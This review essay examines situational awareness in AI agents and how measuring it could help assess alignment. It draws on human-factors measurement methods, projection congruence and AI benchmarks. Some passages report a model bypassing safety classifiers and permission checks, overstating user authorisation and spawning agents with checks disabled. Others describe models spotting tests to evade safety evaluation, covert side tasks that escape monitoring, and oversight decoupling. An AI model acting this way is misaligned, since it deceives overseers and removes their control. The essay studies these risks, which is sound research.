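# Defining and Measuring Situational Awareness in AI Agents, and Its Use in Assessing Alignment

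## What situational awareness and alignment assessment mean

Situational awareness is an actor's knowledge of the circumstances in which it acts. Research on artificial intelligence uses the term in two senses, which come from different fields. Suppose a company runs a coding agent, a language model that can issue commands on a computer and read the results, and an engineer asks it to free disk space on one of the company's servers. In one sense, situational awareness means understanding what is on the server and what the agent's commands will probably do. In the other, it means the agent knows that it is an AI system, and whether this is a live server with customers depending on it or a replica built to test the agent.

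An agent could do well on one question and badly on the other. It might map every directory correctly without knowing whether the machine is real or a replica. Or it might recognize the replica, say from file dates that all fall within the same minute, and still delete the wrong folder. We call the first kind of knowledge task awareness and the second self-related awareness.

### Awareness of the task

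Task awareness is the older idea. It comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and much of the early work concerned military pilots. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1988. *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a National Research Council report on simulating soldiers' decisions, lists nine definitions and calls Endsley's perhaps the most succinct.

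Her definition has three levels. Level 1 is "perception of the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space". On the server, the agent lists the directories and sees that a log folder and a backup folder take up most of the disk. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning". The agent works out that a running database still holds the largest log file open, so deleting the file will free no space until the database closes it, and that the backup folder contains the only copy of the customer records. Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". The agent predicts that restarting the database to release the file would briefly take down the customers' site, and that the disk will fill up again unless someone limits the size of the logs.

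Each level needs the one below it, according to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of research on teams. An agent that never looked inside the backup folder cannot say what losing it would mean, and its forecast of the consequences is a guess. All three levels describe a state of knowledge. How the agent reached that state, by which commands and in what order, is a separate matter that the National Research Council calls situation assessment. (The two terms have the same initials, which has not helped the literature.)

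The field also has concepts for groups. A shared mental model exists when team members have similar long-term knowledge of how their task works and of each other's part in it, so that they can predict one another. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) uses Endsley's definition of team situation awareness, which is the degree to which each member has the awareness their responsibilities require. The two concepts differ mainly in time scale, so the engineer and the agent may share a sound model of how databases write logs and still disagree about what this database is doing right now. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends this framework to AI agents and adds projection congruence, a notion of agreement about the future.

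### Awareness of oneself

The second sense is used in AI safety. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, take the term from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and use it for the skill of identifying which general knowledge is relevant to the model itself and the context in which it runs, and using that knowledge to choose actions. *Taken out of context* (2023) defines the term more narrowly, saying that a model is situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is being tested or deployed. Recognising a test is now called evaluation awareness. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the term applies whether the model states the recognition in words or only its internal activity reveals it.

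The two senses overlap. Ngo and colleagues' first example of self-related knowledge is how humans will respond to the model's behaviour, but an agent that predicts how the engineer will react to losing a folder is also projecting, in Endsley's sense. The National Academies want AI systems to track their own performance and limits so that they can alert a person to step in, and they discuss this "self-awareness" in a chapter on Endsley's concept. The survey *AI Awareness* (2025) uses the single heading of situational awareness for both Endsley's levels and tests of whether a model knows that it is in training, evaluation or deployment. A score with that label may therefore concern the agent's knowledge of its surroundings, of itself, or of both, and readers have to check the test questions to find out which.

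Neither sense implies consciousness. Ngo and colleagues treat self-related awareness as something a behavioural test can detect, and warn against confusing it with awareness in philosophy or psychology. The National Academies give a similar warning in a footnote on AI self-awareness. *Just aware enough* (2026) prefers the word "awareness" for AI systems because it covers their ability to register and respond to changes in the environment, themselves and other agents, and leaves open whether they experience anything.

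### Alignment assessment

An AI system is aligned, roughly, when it pursues what its developers or users intend. Ngo and colleagues describe the alignment problem as the challenge of getting AI systems to aim at what people value or what benefits them, and not at harmful goals that nobody intended. Alignment assessment means gathering evidence on whether a particular system is aligned, including when nobody is checking its behavior. This is hard because an agent's good behavior under observation may reveal little about what it does unobserved.

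In practice, an alignment assessment combines several kinds of investigation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model with different safeguards, covers monitoring of the model's use inside the company, a review of training data, an automated audit of behaviour, honesty tests and analyses of the model's internal activity. The monitoring found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such incidents, together with a few in which the model launched other agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and was not pursuing a goal of its own. That is a judgement about the model's aims, which a log of commands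 does not directly show. An agent that skips a permission check to delete a folder may be overeager to finish its task, or it may have a goal of its own that involves deleting the folder.

Alignment assessment relies on the distinction between capability and propensity. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally describe capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) counts biases, stylistic preferences, personality-like traits and value alignment as propensities. It gives the example of a system that assigns responsibilities badly because of an age or gender bias, although it can find the best assignment when those factors are absent. Making such a system more capable would not obviously fix the problem.

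Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent kept its skill in a new setting but used it to pursue the wrong goal. The agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box required one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agent went on competently collecting keys, even though most of them no longer had a box to open.

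Capabilities and propensities also need different scoring, because more ability does no harm on most tasks, but a tendency can usually be too weak or too strong for the job. Romero and colleagues use a model in which each test item has a lower and an upper bound, $[b_l, b_u]$, on a scale from −3 to +3. If nothing else affects the item, a system should choose the right option when its tendency $\theta$ lies between the bounds, and a wrong one when $\theta$ is too low or too high. On the server, for example, an agent with too little risk aversion deletes the only backup, while one with too much refuses to delete anything, so the disk stays full.

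Alignment assessors need to know both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. This finding affects how far to trust the monitoring that failed to find such tasks, and Anthropic takes it as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It does not show that the model is inclined to attempt covert side tasks.

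Task awareness is a capability, and self-related awareness is mostly one too, though Ngo and colleagues care chiefly about models that use self-related information without prompting, which is partly a matter of propensity. Alignment is a propensity, so any inference from awareness to alignment needs an argument linking the capability to the propensity.

### From a concept to a score

Situational awareness and alignment are constructs, qualities that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from an agent's answers, actions or internal activity. Researchers operationalise a construct by deciding which observations count as evidence of it and how to turn them into a score. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, recommends that evaluators begin by stating what a higher score means. That meaning depends on the theory of measurement. Under one theory, a score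 is an average of performance, while under another it is an estimate of how well the agent has mastered skills that the researcher has specified, and the two scores are not directly comparable.

Romero and colleagues took 28 propensities from the research literature and wrote a seven-level rubric for each, from −3 to +3. A language model then generated multiple-choice items in ten contexts per propensity. In each item, one option serves the stated objective, one expresses the bias and one is wrong for an unrelated reason. A second language model was given the rubric and the finished item, but not the intended range of levels, and judged at which levels the option serving the objective would be correct. Its range matched the intended one at both ends for 30.5% of 8,374 items, and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. So the items approximately fit their rubrics, at least as judged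 by another language model. Romero and colleagues note that this comparison does not estimate the propensities of any AI system.

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Even a carefully conducted test can measure the wrong thing, and researchers check for construct validity in several ways.

Content validity is how fully a test covers what it is meant to measure. A test that asked the disk-space agent only about file sizes would cover only Level 1. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) identifies a similar gap in tests meant to show that a model lacks the situational awareness it would need for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of its own. The tests miss awareness that builds up through retrieval, memory or interaction over many sessions, so the suite covers less than the number of tests suggests.

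Discriminant validity requires that a test distinguish the quality it measures from related ones. The same review notes that a model could fail those tests because it lacks persistence or skill with tools, even if it understands its situation. A high score can also mislead. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that a model that recognises a public benchmark may have memorised it. It also cites a moderate correlation between scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Some correlation is expected, since knowledge about oneself is still knowledge, but it leaves unclear how much of the score reflects self-knowledge. Human factors researchers faced this problem first, and in 1998 the National Research Council called it "daunting" to define situation awareness so that it was both measurable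 and distinct from attention, perception and workload.

Different measures of the same quality should also agree with each other, a property called convergent validity. Suppose the engineer pauses the agent and asks about the backup folder. The agent answers that the folder is irreplaceable, then deletes it a minute later. Its answer and its action give conflicting measurements of its awareness. But perhaps the agent understood and did not care, in which case the mismatch reflects its priorities rather than a flaw in the measure of awareness.

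Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts something else that matters. There is respectable evidence that measures of people's task awareness have it. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where awareness predicted performance, in military aviation and other domains. Without the number of studies that looked for this link and didn't find it, we can't tell how often awareness predicts performance. These results also don't show that awareness predicts alignment, since a pilot's excellent grasp of the airspace is evidence that he will fly well but not evidence of his loyalties.

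Lou and colleagues argue that people cannot rigorously assess an agent's alignment in a human-AI team until they can measure what the agent perceives, understands and expects. Researchers discuss self-related awareness mainly as a threat. *Taken out of context* warns that a model that can tell testing from deployment could score well on safety tests and then act harmfully once in use. Can measurements of either kind of awareness serve as evidence that an agent is aligned?

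## The case for comparing what agents and people expect to happen

Lou and colleagues think that measuring task awareness can help to assess alignment, provided the measurements include what the agent expects to happen. They write about one person working with one AI agent, and they use "alignment" to mean "sustained coherence between human intentions and the agent's evolving decision policies". An engineer who gives the disk-space job to an agent therefore has to keep checking, for as long as they work together, whether what the agent is going to do still fits what she wants.

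### Why agreement on an output is not enough

Older AI systems were easier to check. A symbolic planner chose among actions that its designers had listed in advance. A conventional machine learning model made kinds of mistakes that researchers could characterise, and its objective stayed fixed until a person changed it. Lou and colleagues accept that the outputs of such systems were a reasonable guide to whether they were misaligned.

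An agent built on a language model decides what to do as it goes. If told to free disk space, it may list directories, install a tool, pass part of the job to another agent and rewrite its plan after an error message. An engineer cannot review all of these steps beforehand because the agent hasn't chosen them yet. Lou and colleagues call this trajectory uncertainty.

The agent's outputs are also hard to verify. It may explain fluently why the old logs are safe to remove, but fluency is poor evidence that it checked. Often there is also no single right answer, because the best cleanup plan depends on the company's priorities.

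Finally, the agent can change between jobs. Its developer may update the model, someone may edit its standing instructions, or it may gain a new tool or a longer memory. An engineer who learned in March how the agent behaves may be working with a different decision policy in June, perhaps without knowing it.

Human colleagues also improvise and change their minds, but shared norms and accountability limit how far they stray. A new administrator who thought of wiping a backup would probably mention it first. Lou and colleagues argue that agents lack these constraints. Agents also build a model of the person they work with, so an agent's output for the engineer depends partly on preferences she never stated but the agent inferred.

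Suppose the engineer looks at the server on Monday and agrees with the agent that compressing the logs was the right move. The agent may have left the backups alone because it understood that they were the only copy, or because the logs came first in the alphabet. The result on Monday is the same either way, but on Tuesday, with no logs left to compress, an agent that was working alphabetically might move on to the backups. Lou and colleagues conclude that an assessor has to examine what the agent perceives, comprehends and projects, as well as its output. They draw some support from research on human teams by Mathieu and colleagues, who found that coordination often breaks down because team members structure a task differently, even when they agree on the facts.

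Projection matters most in this argument because two parties can share all the facts and still expect different things to happen. Lou and colleagues define projection congruence as the degree to which a person and an AI "anticipate comparable future trajectories and assign similar weightings to competing objectives over time".

Suppose the engineer and the agent both expect a database restart to free 40 gigabytes and take the customers' site down for two minutes. She would never accept that during business hours, but the agent considers two minutes of downtime a minor drawback. Their priorities differ even though their forecasts match. Alternatively, they may both put uptime first, but the agent expects the restart to take two seconds. The definition counts both cases as incongruent, so it combines beliefs with values, and that choice is open to objection.

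In either case, the mismatch exists before anyone types the restart command. Comparing expectations could reveal it while the engineer can still step in, whereas an audit of the agent's actions would reveal it after the outage. Lou and colleagues want organisations to catch misalignment before it shows up in results. They expect the benefit to depend on the task. A temporary mismatch may be tolerable in routine work, but in complex or creative work a small difference in interpretation can grow with each step that builds on it.

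### What an assessor would have to observe

Most studies of human-AI teams have measured only the humans' situational awareness. Lou and colleagues want a parallel account of the AI's awareness, which they provisionally define as an evolving system of representations with three parts, one for each of Endsley's levels.

| Level | What the AI represents | What an assessor could examine |
|---|---|---|
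| Perception | Cues about the task and the person | Attention distributions, feature-attribution maps, structured summaries of the inputs attended to |
| Comprehension | The structure of the task and the person's inferred intent | Concept activation tests, counterfactual explanations |
| Projection | Future states of the task and trade-offs between values | Structured records of the future states under consideration |

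At the level of perception, the cues include the person's instructions, preferences, habits and tone. If the engineer mentions that auditors are visiting this week and the agent ignores the remark, its later reasoning about which logs to keep will be based on incomplete information. Researchers use attention distributions and feature-attribution maps to try to estimate which parts of the input a model drew on.

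At the level of comprehension, the assessor wants to know how the agent has divided up the job and what it thinks the engineer wants. A concept activation test looks for a human concept, such as "irreplaceable", in the model's internal activity. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the decision, for example that the agent would have deleted the backup folder if a second copy had existed. Both methods are interpretability tools, and they have their own problems.

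For projection, Lou and colleagues list several properties to assess. Depth is how far ahead the system looks, breadth is how many alternative courses it considers, and revision frequency is how often it updates its expectations. The assessor also needs to know how much weight the system gives each objective. An agent may plan thirty commands ahead but consider only this afternoon, while the engineer is thinking about how full the disk will be in three months. They could then disagree about the best plan even if both have their facts right. Giving the agent a longer horizon would address that disagreement, but it would not help if the agent already shared the engineer's horizon and cared less about uptime.

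Because a planning agent can consider many futures at once, Lou and colleagues want assessors to compare distributions, meaning all the outcomes each party considers possible and how likely it considers each one. For example, the engineer and the agent might both predict that nobody will notice if the agent deletes last year's logs, but the engineer puts the chance of losing something important at 2% and the agent puts it at 30%. Although they agree on the most likely outcome, either the agent is about to take what it regards as a serious risk, or it knows something the engineer has missed. Several formulas could measure this gap, and Lou and colleagues do not choose one.

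Lou and colleagues also want the comparison repeated, because an agent can revise its expectations many times while the person is still reading the last update. If the two agree at nine in the morning and again at five, they may still have disagreed at noon, when the agent deleted a folder. They propose long-running experiments to find out whether congruence settles, drifts or oscillates.

They acknowledge three obstacles. Many large models do not expose their internal states in a readable form. People tend to think about a task in symbols or stories, while a model's representations are spread over many numbers, so someone has to translate before comparing them. And a company rarely has a single set of priorities. If the security team wants to keep logs for a year and the finance team wants a smaller storage bill, an agent congruent with one team will be incongruent with the other, though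 each team's priorities may seem reasonable.

### Earlier attempts to put the two kinds of awareness side by side

In *A framework for representing agent and human situation awareness*, Jones, Connors and Endsley (2011) asked how a software agent could form, maintain and internally represent comprehension and projection. They also considered how the agent's awareness and the human operator's affect each other, including when the two conflict. Their framework was theoretical and meant to help others operationalise agent awareness. Fifteen years later, Lou and colleagues still list how to do this as an open question.

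Researchers have made more progress on the narrower problem of showing people what an agent is doing and what it expects. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, introduced a model of what an agent should display. The model starts with the agent's current state, goals and plans, then adds its reasoning and constraints, and then its predictions, with their uncertainty and the chance of success. A later review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes several experiments that used the model.

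Selkowitz and colleagues had participants watch for threats in a simulated infantry mission while keeping track of a robot that carried the squad's supplies. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display. The experimenters measured awareness with questions in the style of freeze probes, which pause a task and ask what is happening and what will happen next. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display included the robot's predictions than when it showed only the robot's state and reasons. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for roughly 6 or 7% of the variation in these scores. Adding the robot's uncertainty to the display did not improve the scores further.

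In a second line of work, an agent proposed plans for a group of unmanned vehicles and participants decided which plan to use. Mercado and colleagues found that people performed best when the display included predictions, and were also best at accepting the agent's good recommendations and rejecting its bad ones. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with small changes and again found that people performed best with the display that showed the most information, although they took longer to respond.

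More information did not always help. Wright and colleagues gave participants an assistant that suggested route changes for a convoy. When the assistant added a reason, such as dense fog ahead, participants followed it less complacently and chose better routes. When it also gave the age of the information, the benefit disappeared. Participants reported more trust in the assistant under the two conditions in which they performed worse, so an operator can feel that she and an agent agree while supervising it poorly.

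These experiments are the closest available to direct evidence for the proposal. They show that people can use an agent's projections when a display presents them clearly. The experimenters measured human awareness, performance and trust, so whether an agent's projections reveal its alignment remains open. In the vehicle-planning study, the agent was a simulation that the experimenters could reconfigure, so they did not have to question whether the displayed projection was what the agent expected, as someone assessing a language model would.

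The 2018 review also makes the transparency model two-way, so that the person shares goals, reasoning and projections with the agent too. Projection congruence depends on this step because it requires a record of both the person's expectations and the agent's.

Sanneman and Shah (2022) start from what the person needs to know in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*. At the level of projection, they want explanations of what a system will do next, what it would do in a similar case, and what it would take to get a different result. Their framework covers both agents and systems that don't plan, such as image classifiers. To test an explanation, they suggest comparing the user's knowledge with the true state of affairs. Projection congruence instead compares two sets of expectations with each other, and both could be wrong.

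In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley extends her concept to these teams and divides the awareness they need into taskwork (the job and its surroundings), agent (the AI itself) and teamwork (how the members coordinate). She prefers displays that show what the AI is doing now and expects to do, because explanations mostly look backward and serve to build a general understanding of the system. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), she asks that AI systems show people what the systems perceive, how they interpret it, what they project, and what their goals and intended actions are. She adds that real teaming would require a shared understanding of goals and plans. Her list already includes much of what Lou and colleagues want to measure. They also treat the weighting of objectives as part of projection and use the comparison to assess alignment, whereas most of the earlier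 work aimed at coordination and performance.

The National Academies want the situation models of people and AI systems to match where their goals and responsibilities overlap, but treat how much shared awareness is necessary as a question for research. They expect frequent mismatches because people and AI systems take in information through different channels and interpret it differently. The definition they use for human teams covers only the information that members need in common, so the engineer does not need to share the agent's expectations about every temporary file. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) goes further, using the word "consonance" instead of "congruence" to avoid implying that human and machine goals must be identical. An agent concerned with free space and an engineer concerned with uptime could then work together well as long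 as their aims did not contradict each other. Consonance seems the better standard for a team, since an agent that expected exactly what the engineer expected would have little to tell her.

Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that people and intelligent autonomous systems cannot share awareness, partly because the systems cannot reason about what would have happened if things had been different.

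### How agreement can mislead

Lou and colleagues raise several objections to their own idea. The traditional theory of team awareness assumes that people who keep sharing what they know will converge on a better shared picture. They argue that people and agents may converge quickly but gain little from it. An agent that presents a tidy plan in the first minute can shape how the engineer sees everything that follows, and she may stop looking for alternatives. The agent then learns from her reactions, which its own plan has already shaped. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* describes the human side of this loop, in which people anchor on an AI's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it.

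A congruence score could therefore rise because the person's expectations have shifted toward the agent's. An assessor could guard against this by recording the engineer's expectations before she sees the agent's. That would work for the first plan of the day, but by the tenth, the previous nine would have influenced her expectations considerably.

Agreement between an agent and a person can also fade over time. Suppose that in March the engineer teaches the agent never to restart the database during business hours, and the agent plans accordingly. By June it may weigh speed against uptime differently, so the correction no longer has the effect she intended. Lou and colleagues call this "corrective obsolescence" and warn that the gap may stay hidden while priorities shift gradually, then appear suddenly. Endsley wants developers to test changes to an AI system with human users before each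 deployment. A congruence score should likewise include a date and a model version.

The most serious limit is what Lou and colleagues call "oversight decoupling", in which a person and an agent share an awareness of the task but the person loses effective control of the agent. The engineer and the agent may agree that the disk is 60% full, that the logs are compressed and that the site is up, but the agent has begun to treat her past approvals as standing permission to delete things. Because she sees good results and sensible explanations, she infers that she is in control.

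Projection congruence might capture the change in the agent's policy, but only if the engineer can read the agent's projections accurately. In this example, she and the agent agree about the present state of the server. If she could also see what the agent expected to do next week, and how much weight it gave to asking her first, the change may well show up as incongruence. However, oversight decoupling arises precisely when changes in the agent's policy are opaque.

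In addition to the measure, Lou and colleagues recommend checkpoints at which a person must renew the agent's authority, for instance before the agent extends a plan beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to outside tools. In their view, a team like this needs clear authority and accountability as well as shared awareness.

### A proposal without a metric

*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* is a research agenda. Lou and colleagues report no experiment and supply no metric, and one of their research questions is which metrics could quantify the overlap in expected task states and the agreement in priorities. The case for projection congruence therefore rests on an argument and on findings about related subjects, such as human teams and how people take advice from algorithms.

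Other recent proposals are at a similar stage. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, sets out ten requirements for "artificial situation awareness" in safety-critical work and sketches a design for simulated air traffic control. Several software agents watch the traffic and continuously forecast conflicts. If one predicts a conflict between two aircraft in four minutes and another expects it to resolve itself, a supervisor agent reconciles the two forecasts before anything reaches the human controller. This spares the controller some confusion but also hides the spread of forecasts that Lou and colleagues want to compare. An assessor could recover the spread from the system's logs, which record each step. Hildebrandt also notes that agents built on the same underlying model are likely to make related errors, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears.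 He rates how well different designs could, in principle, meet the ten requirements.

In *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration*, a position paper on software teams, Metzger (2026) argues that researchers can measure an agent's alignment without running it, from its specification, prompts and constraints. He defines alignment as how faithfully an agent's scope, potential actions, outputs and constraints match people's expectations and the project's rules. His rapid review of the literature found few alignment metrics specific to software engineering, and none with an operational definition.

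Metzger plans to build such metrics from several sources. He would borrow measures of how self-contained a component is from software architecture, to judge whether an agent's job is too broad to test or so narrow that coordinating many agents becomes a burden. He takes other questions from research on human-computer interaction, such as whether it is clear when the agent may act alone and when it must consult a person, and how easily someone can trace its errors. For the disk-space agent, a static check might show that its instructions don't forbid deleting the only backup. The company could fix this the same afternoon without finding out what the agent expects.

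A static check has the same weakness that led Lou and colleagues to ask for repeated measurement. An agent's specification can stay identical while its developer replaces the model that interprets it. A rule against deleting sole backups also does little good if the agent wrongly believes that a second copy exists. A static check and a comparison of expectations would catch different failures, so a careful company would want both.

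Metzger plans to monitor teams at work to see whether agents with better static scores later collaborate better and deviate less from the agreed process. Projection congruence needs a similar test. Lou and colleagues could record what the person and the agent in many pairs each expect to happen, then check whether pairs with low congruence had more deleted backups and unwanted restarts.

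## Measuring awareness of a task, in people and in AI agents

Comparing what a person and an agent expect requires a way to record it. For decades, human factors researchers have recorded what people perceive, understand and expect. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and counted 38 tools. Some ask people to rate their own awareness, some ask an observer to rate it, some use questions with right and wrong answers, and some track physical signals such as eye movements. There is no agreed standard. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that testers must often show that a new system maintains or improves its operators' awareness, yet have no single method of quantifying it.

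### Freezing the task

Moens and colleagues recommend the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a freeze probe that Endsley designed, as the best current practice. The experimenter first works out what the operator needs to know through a goal-directed task analysis, which lists the operator's goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision requires at each of Endsley's three levels. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, did this for people guiding 20 simulated robots towards a target. The operators had to keep robots out of hazardous areas, so they needed to know, among other things, where the hazards were and how many robots they had already lost. The experimenters turned needs like these into the SAGAT questions.

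The participant then does the task in a simulator. At a moment she can't predict, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the displays so she can't look up the answers, and asks her the questions. The experimenter scores her answers against the true state of the simulation, or against the answers of experts who know everything about it.

In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) had 31 participants each spend 24 minutes on a simulated flight deck, watching dials, answering the radio, taking over from an autopilot when it failed, and pumping fuel between tanks. The simulation froze twelve times. At each freeze, the participant answered 18 yes-or-no questions drawn at random from a bank of 91, six each on perception, comprehension and projection. A perception question might be whether a certain pump is on. A comprehension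 question might be whether the fuel in a tank is rising or falling, which depends on all the pumps connected to it. A projection question might be whether the tank will drop below its lower limit in the next 30 seconds. Participants earned money for correct answers and lost money for every second that something on the flight deck was out of range, so they couldn't profit by neglecting the flying to prepare for the questions.

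Six yes-or-no questions make a coarse measure. Someone guessing at random gets at least five right about 11% of the time, so the scores become informative only over many freezes. But with many freezes, questions repeat. Each participant answered 216 questions from a bank of 91, so the average question came up more than twice, and people may have learned what to watch. Moens and colleagues advise leaving three to six minutes between freezes and asking about 10 to 15 questions each time, whereas Smith and colleagues froze the task every 1.5 to 2.5 minutes.

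They needed the scores to test whether sensors could replace the questions. Participants wore equipment that recorded brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance, and the researchers fitted models to predict each score from these signals. They report the models' accuracy as $Q^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction of unseen scores and 0 for doing no better than guessing the average. It was 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total. The sensors therefore give some information about how well a person anticipates what comes next, but they can't yet replace the questions.

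### Asking during the task, or afterwards

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) can be used for tasks that can't be paused, because the operator keeps working with the displays visible. The experimenter announces a question, the operator accepts it when she is ready, and the experimenter records her answer and how long she took to give it. A fast correct answer suggests that she already knew it, or at least knew where to look. A slow answer is harder to interpret because she may have been busy. Since she can put off a question until things calm down, SPAM tends to measure her awareness at quieter moments.

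The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks no questions about the task at all. After it ends, the operator rates ten items from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands on her attention (instability, complexity and variability). Four concern the supply of attention she had available (arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity). The last three concern her understanding (the quantity and quality of the information, and her familiarity with the situation). With $D$, $S$ and $U$ as the totals for demand, supply and understanding, the score is

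$$\text{SART} = U - (D - S).$$

The score can range from −14 to 46. Suppose an operator on a busy shift rates her understanding at 15, demand at 18 and supply at 20, for a score of 17. Her colleague on a quiet shift rates his understanding at 10, demand at 6 and supply at 22, for a score of 26. By this formula he is more aware than she is, mostly because he rated demand much lower.

The evidence on SART is roughly what one would expect from its formula. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and question-based measures, while SART scores do vary with workload and confidence. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after a success. Wattearachchi and colleagues, however, did find a correlation between SART and SAGAT in a study of 31 operators. Still, SART seems more useful as a measure of how aware people feel, which matters when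 an overconfident operator stops checking.

### How well the measures work

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT with SPAM. It calculated each measure's sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which the measure detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as between two display designs. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5% across 152 studies, and 94% across the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM's was 64%. SAGAT was also less disruptive, even though it stops the task. None of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload, whereas 6 of 15 found that SPAM did.

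It is easy to read too much into these sensitivity figures, because nobody knows independently whether the better display improved awareness in a given study. When SAGAT found no difference, the display may not have improved awareness. Using SAGAT "as intended" also included having an adequate sample, and a larger sample helps any measure detect a difference. Moens and colleagues add that all the evidence they found for SAGAT's validity came from reviews by Endsley, although those reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers. There is little evidence on reliability. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 0.7 is a common minimum.

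Endsley also found that SAGAT scores predicted performance. Shared awareness, calculated from team members' SAGAT scores, predicted how well the team did, which is about as close as this literature comes to the comparison Lou and colleagues propose. But *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020) re-examined the 46 published papers behind Endsley's figures on prediction and found that counting only statistically significant results, rather than including every reported effect, makes the link look stronger than it is.

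Bakdash and colleagues (2021) then carried out a wider meta-analysis of 678 effects from 77 papers, using ten measures of awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, so awareness scores accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for an individual effect ran from −0.15 to 0.60. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), reports a moderate positive association. People who know more about what is going on tend to perform better, but an assessor can't predict much about an operator's performance from her awareness score alone. There is no reason to assume that the link is stronger for AI agents.

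### What benchmarks show about AI models

SA-Bench, introduced in *Towards Benchmarking Situational Awareness of Large Language Models* (Tang, Chu and colleagues, 2024), is the earliest of the three tests of AI models' situational awareness discussed here. It has 1,966 multiple-choice questions. About half give the model technical data on ships and ask, for example, which vessel suits a mission or how several vessels could work together. These questions test Levels 1 and 2 together, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model missed a fact or misunderstood it. The rest test Level 3 by having the model read news articles and forecast details such as when an event will happen, where an attack will occur or which countries will cooperate.

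People scored 85.6 overall, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 67.5. Among the forecasts, GPT-4o did worst on timing, scoring 48.5 against 82.4 for people. Developers have long since replaced GPT-4o, so these scores are out of date. Annotators decided the correct answers by majority vote, apparently for the forecasts too, so a model could earn points for predicting what the annotators expected, whether or not it happened. SAGAT avoids this problem because the experimenter can check the answers against the simulator.

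*SAW-Bench* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests perception from the viewpoint of a moving person. Its 2,071 questions are about 786 videos that people recorded with camera glasses while walking around rooms, courtyards and car parks. The model has to work out where the wearer is standing, what shape her path took, how she could walk back, what changed between two visits, and whether some action is physically possible. Two graduate students with unlimited time scored 91.6%, and the best of 23 models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 53.9%. Random guessing would score about 27%.

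| Part of the benchmark | People | Best model overall |
|---|---|---|
| SA-Bench: ships (Levels 1 and 2) | 88.7 | 71.9 |
| SA-Bench: forecasts (Level 3) | 82.1 | 62.5 |
| SAW-Bench: own location | 94.0 | 48.5 |
| SAW-Bench: direction relative to the start | 89.4 | 41.1 |
| SAW-Bench: shape of the route | 97.6 | 64.8 |
| SAW-Bench: route back | 93.0 | 61.6 |
| SAW-Bench: changes in the scene | 88.5 | 66.0 |
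| SAW-Bench: whether an action is possible | 79.0 | 71.0 |

When the wearer walked in a straight line but kept turning her head, Gemini 3 Flash described her path as a zigzag in 60% of cases. Models also tended to answer as if an object that had left the frame no longer existed. A coding agent could make a similar mistake with a directory it listed an hour ago. Li, Han and colleagues also gave the questions to GPT-5.2 without the video, and it scored 31.3%, so the questions are hard to answer from general knowledge. Adding a written caption of each video did not change the score.

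*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest scope. It tested 18 models on 14,381 items covering metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. It also gave 153 of the items to 12 engineers, 12 PhD students and 12 high-school students. On situational awareness, the median model beat the best of these groups by 8.7%.

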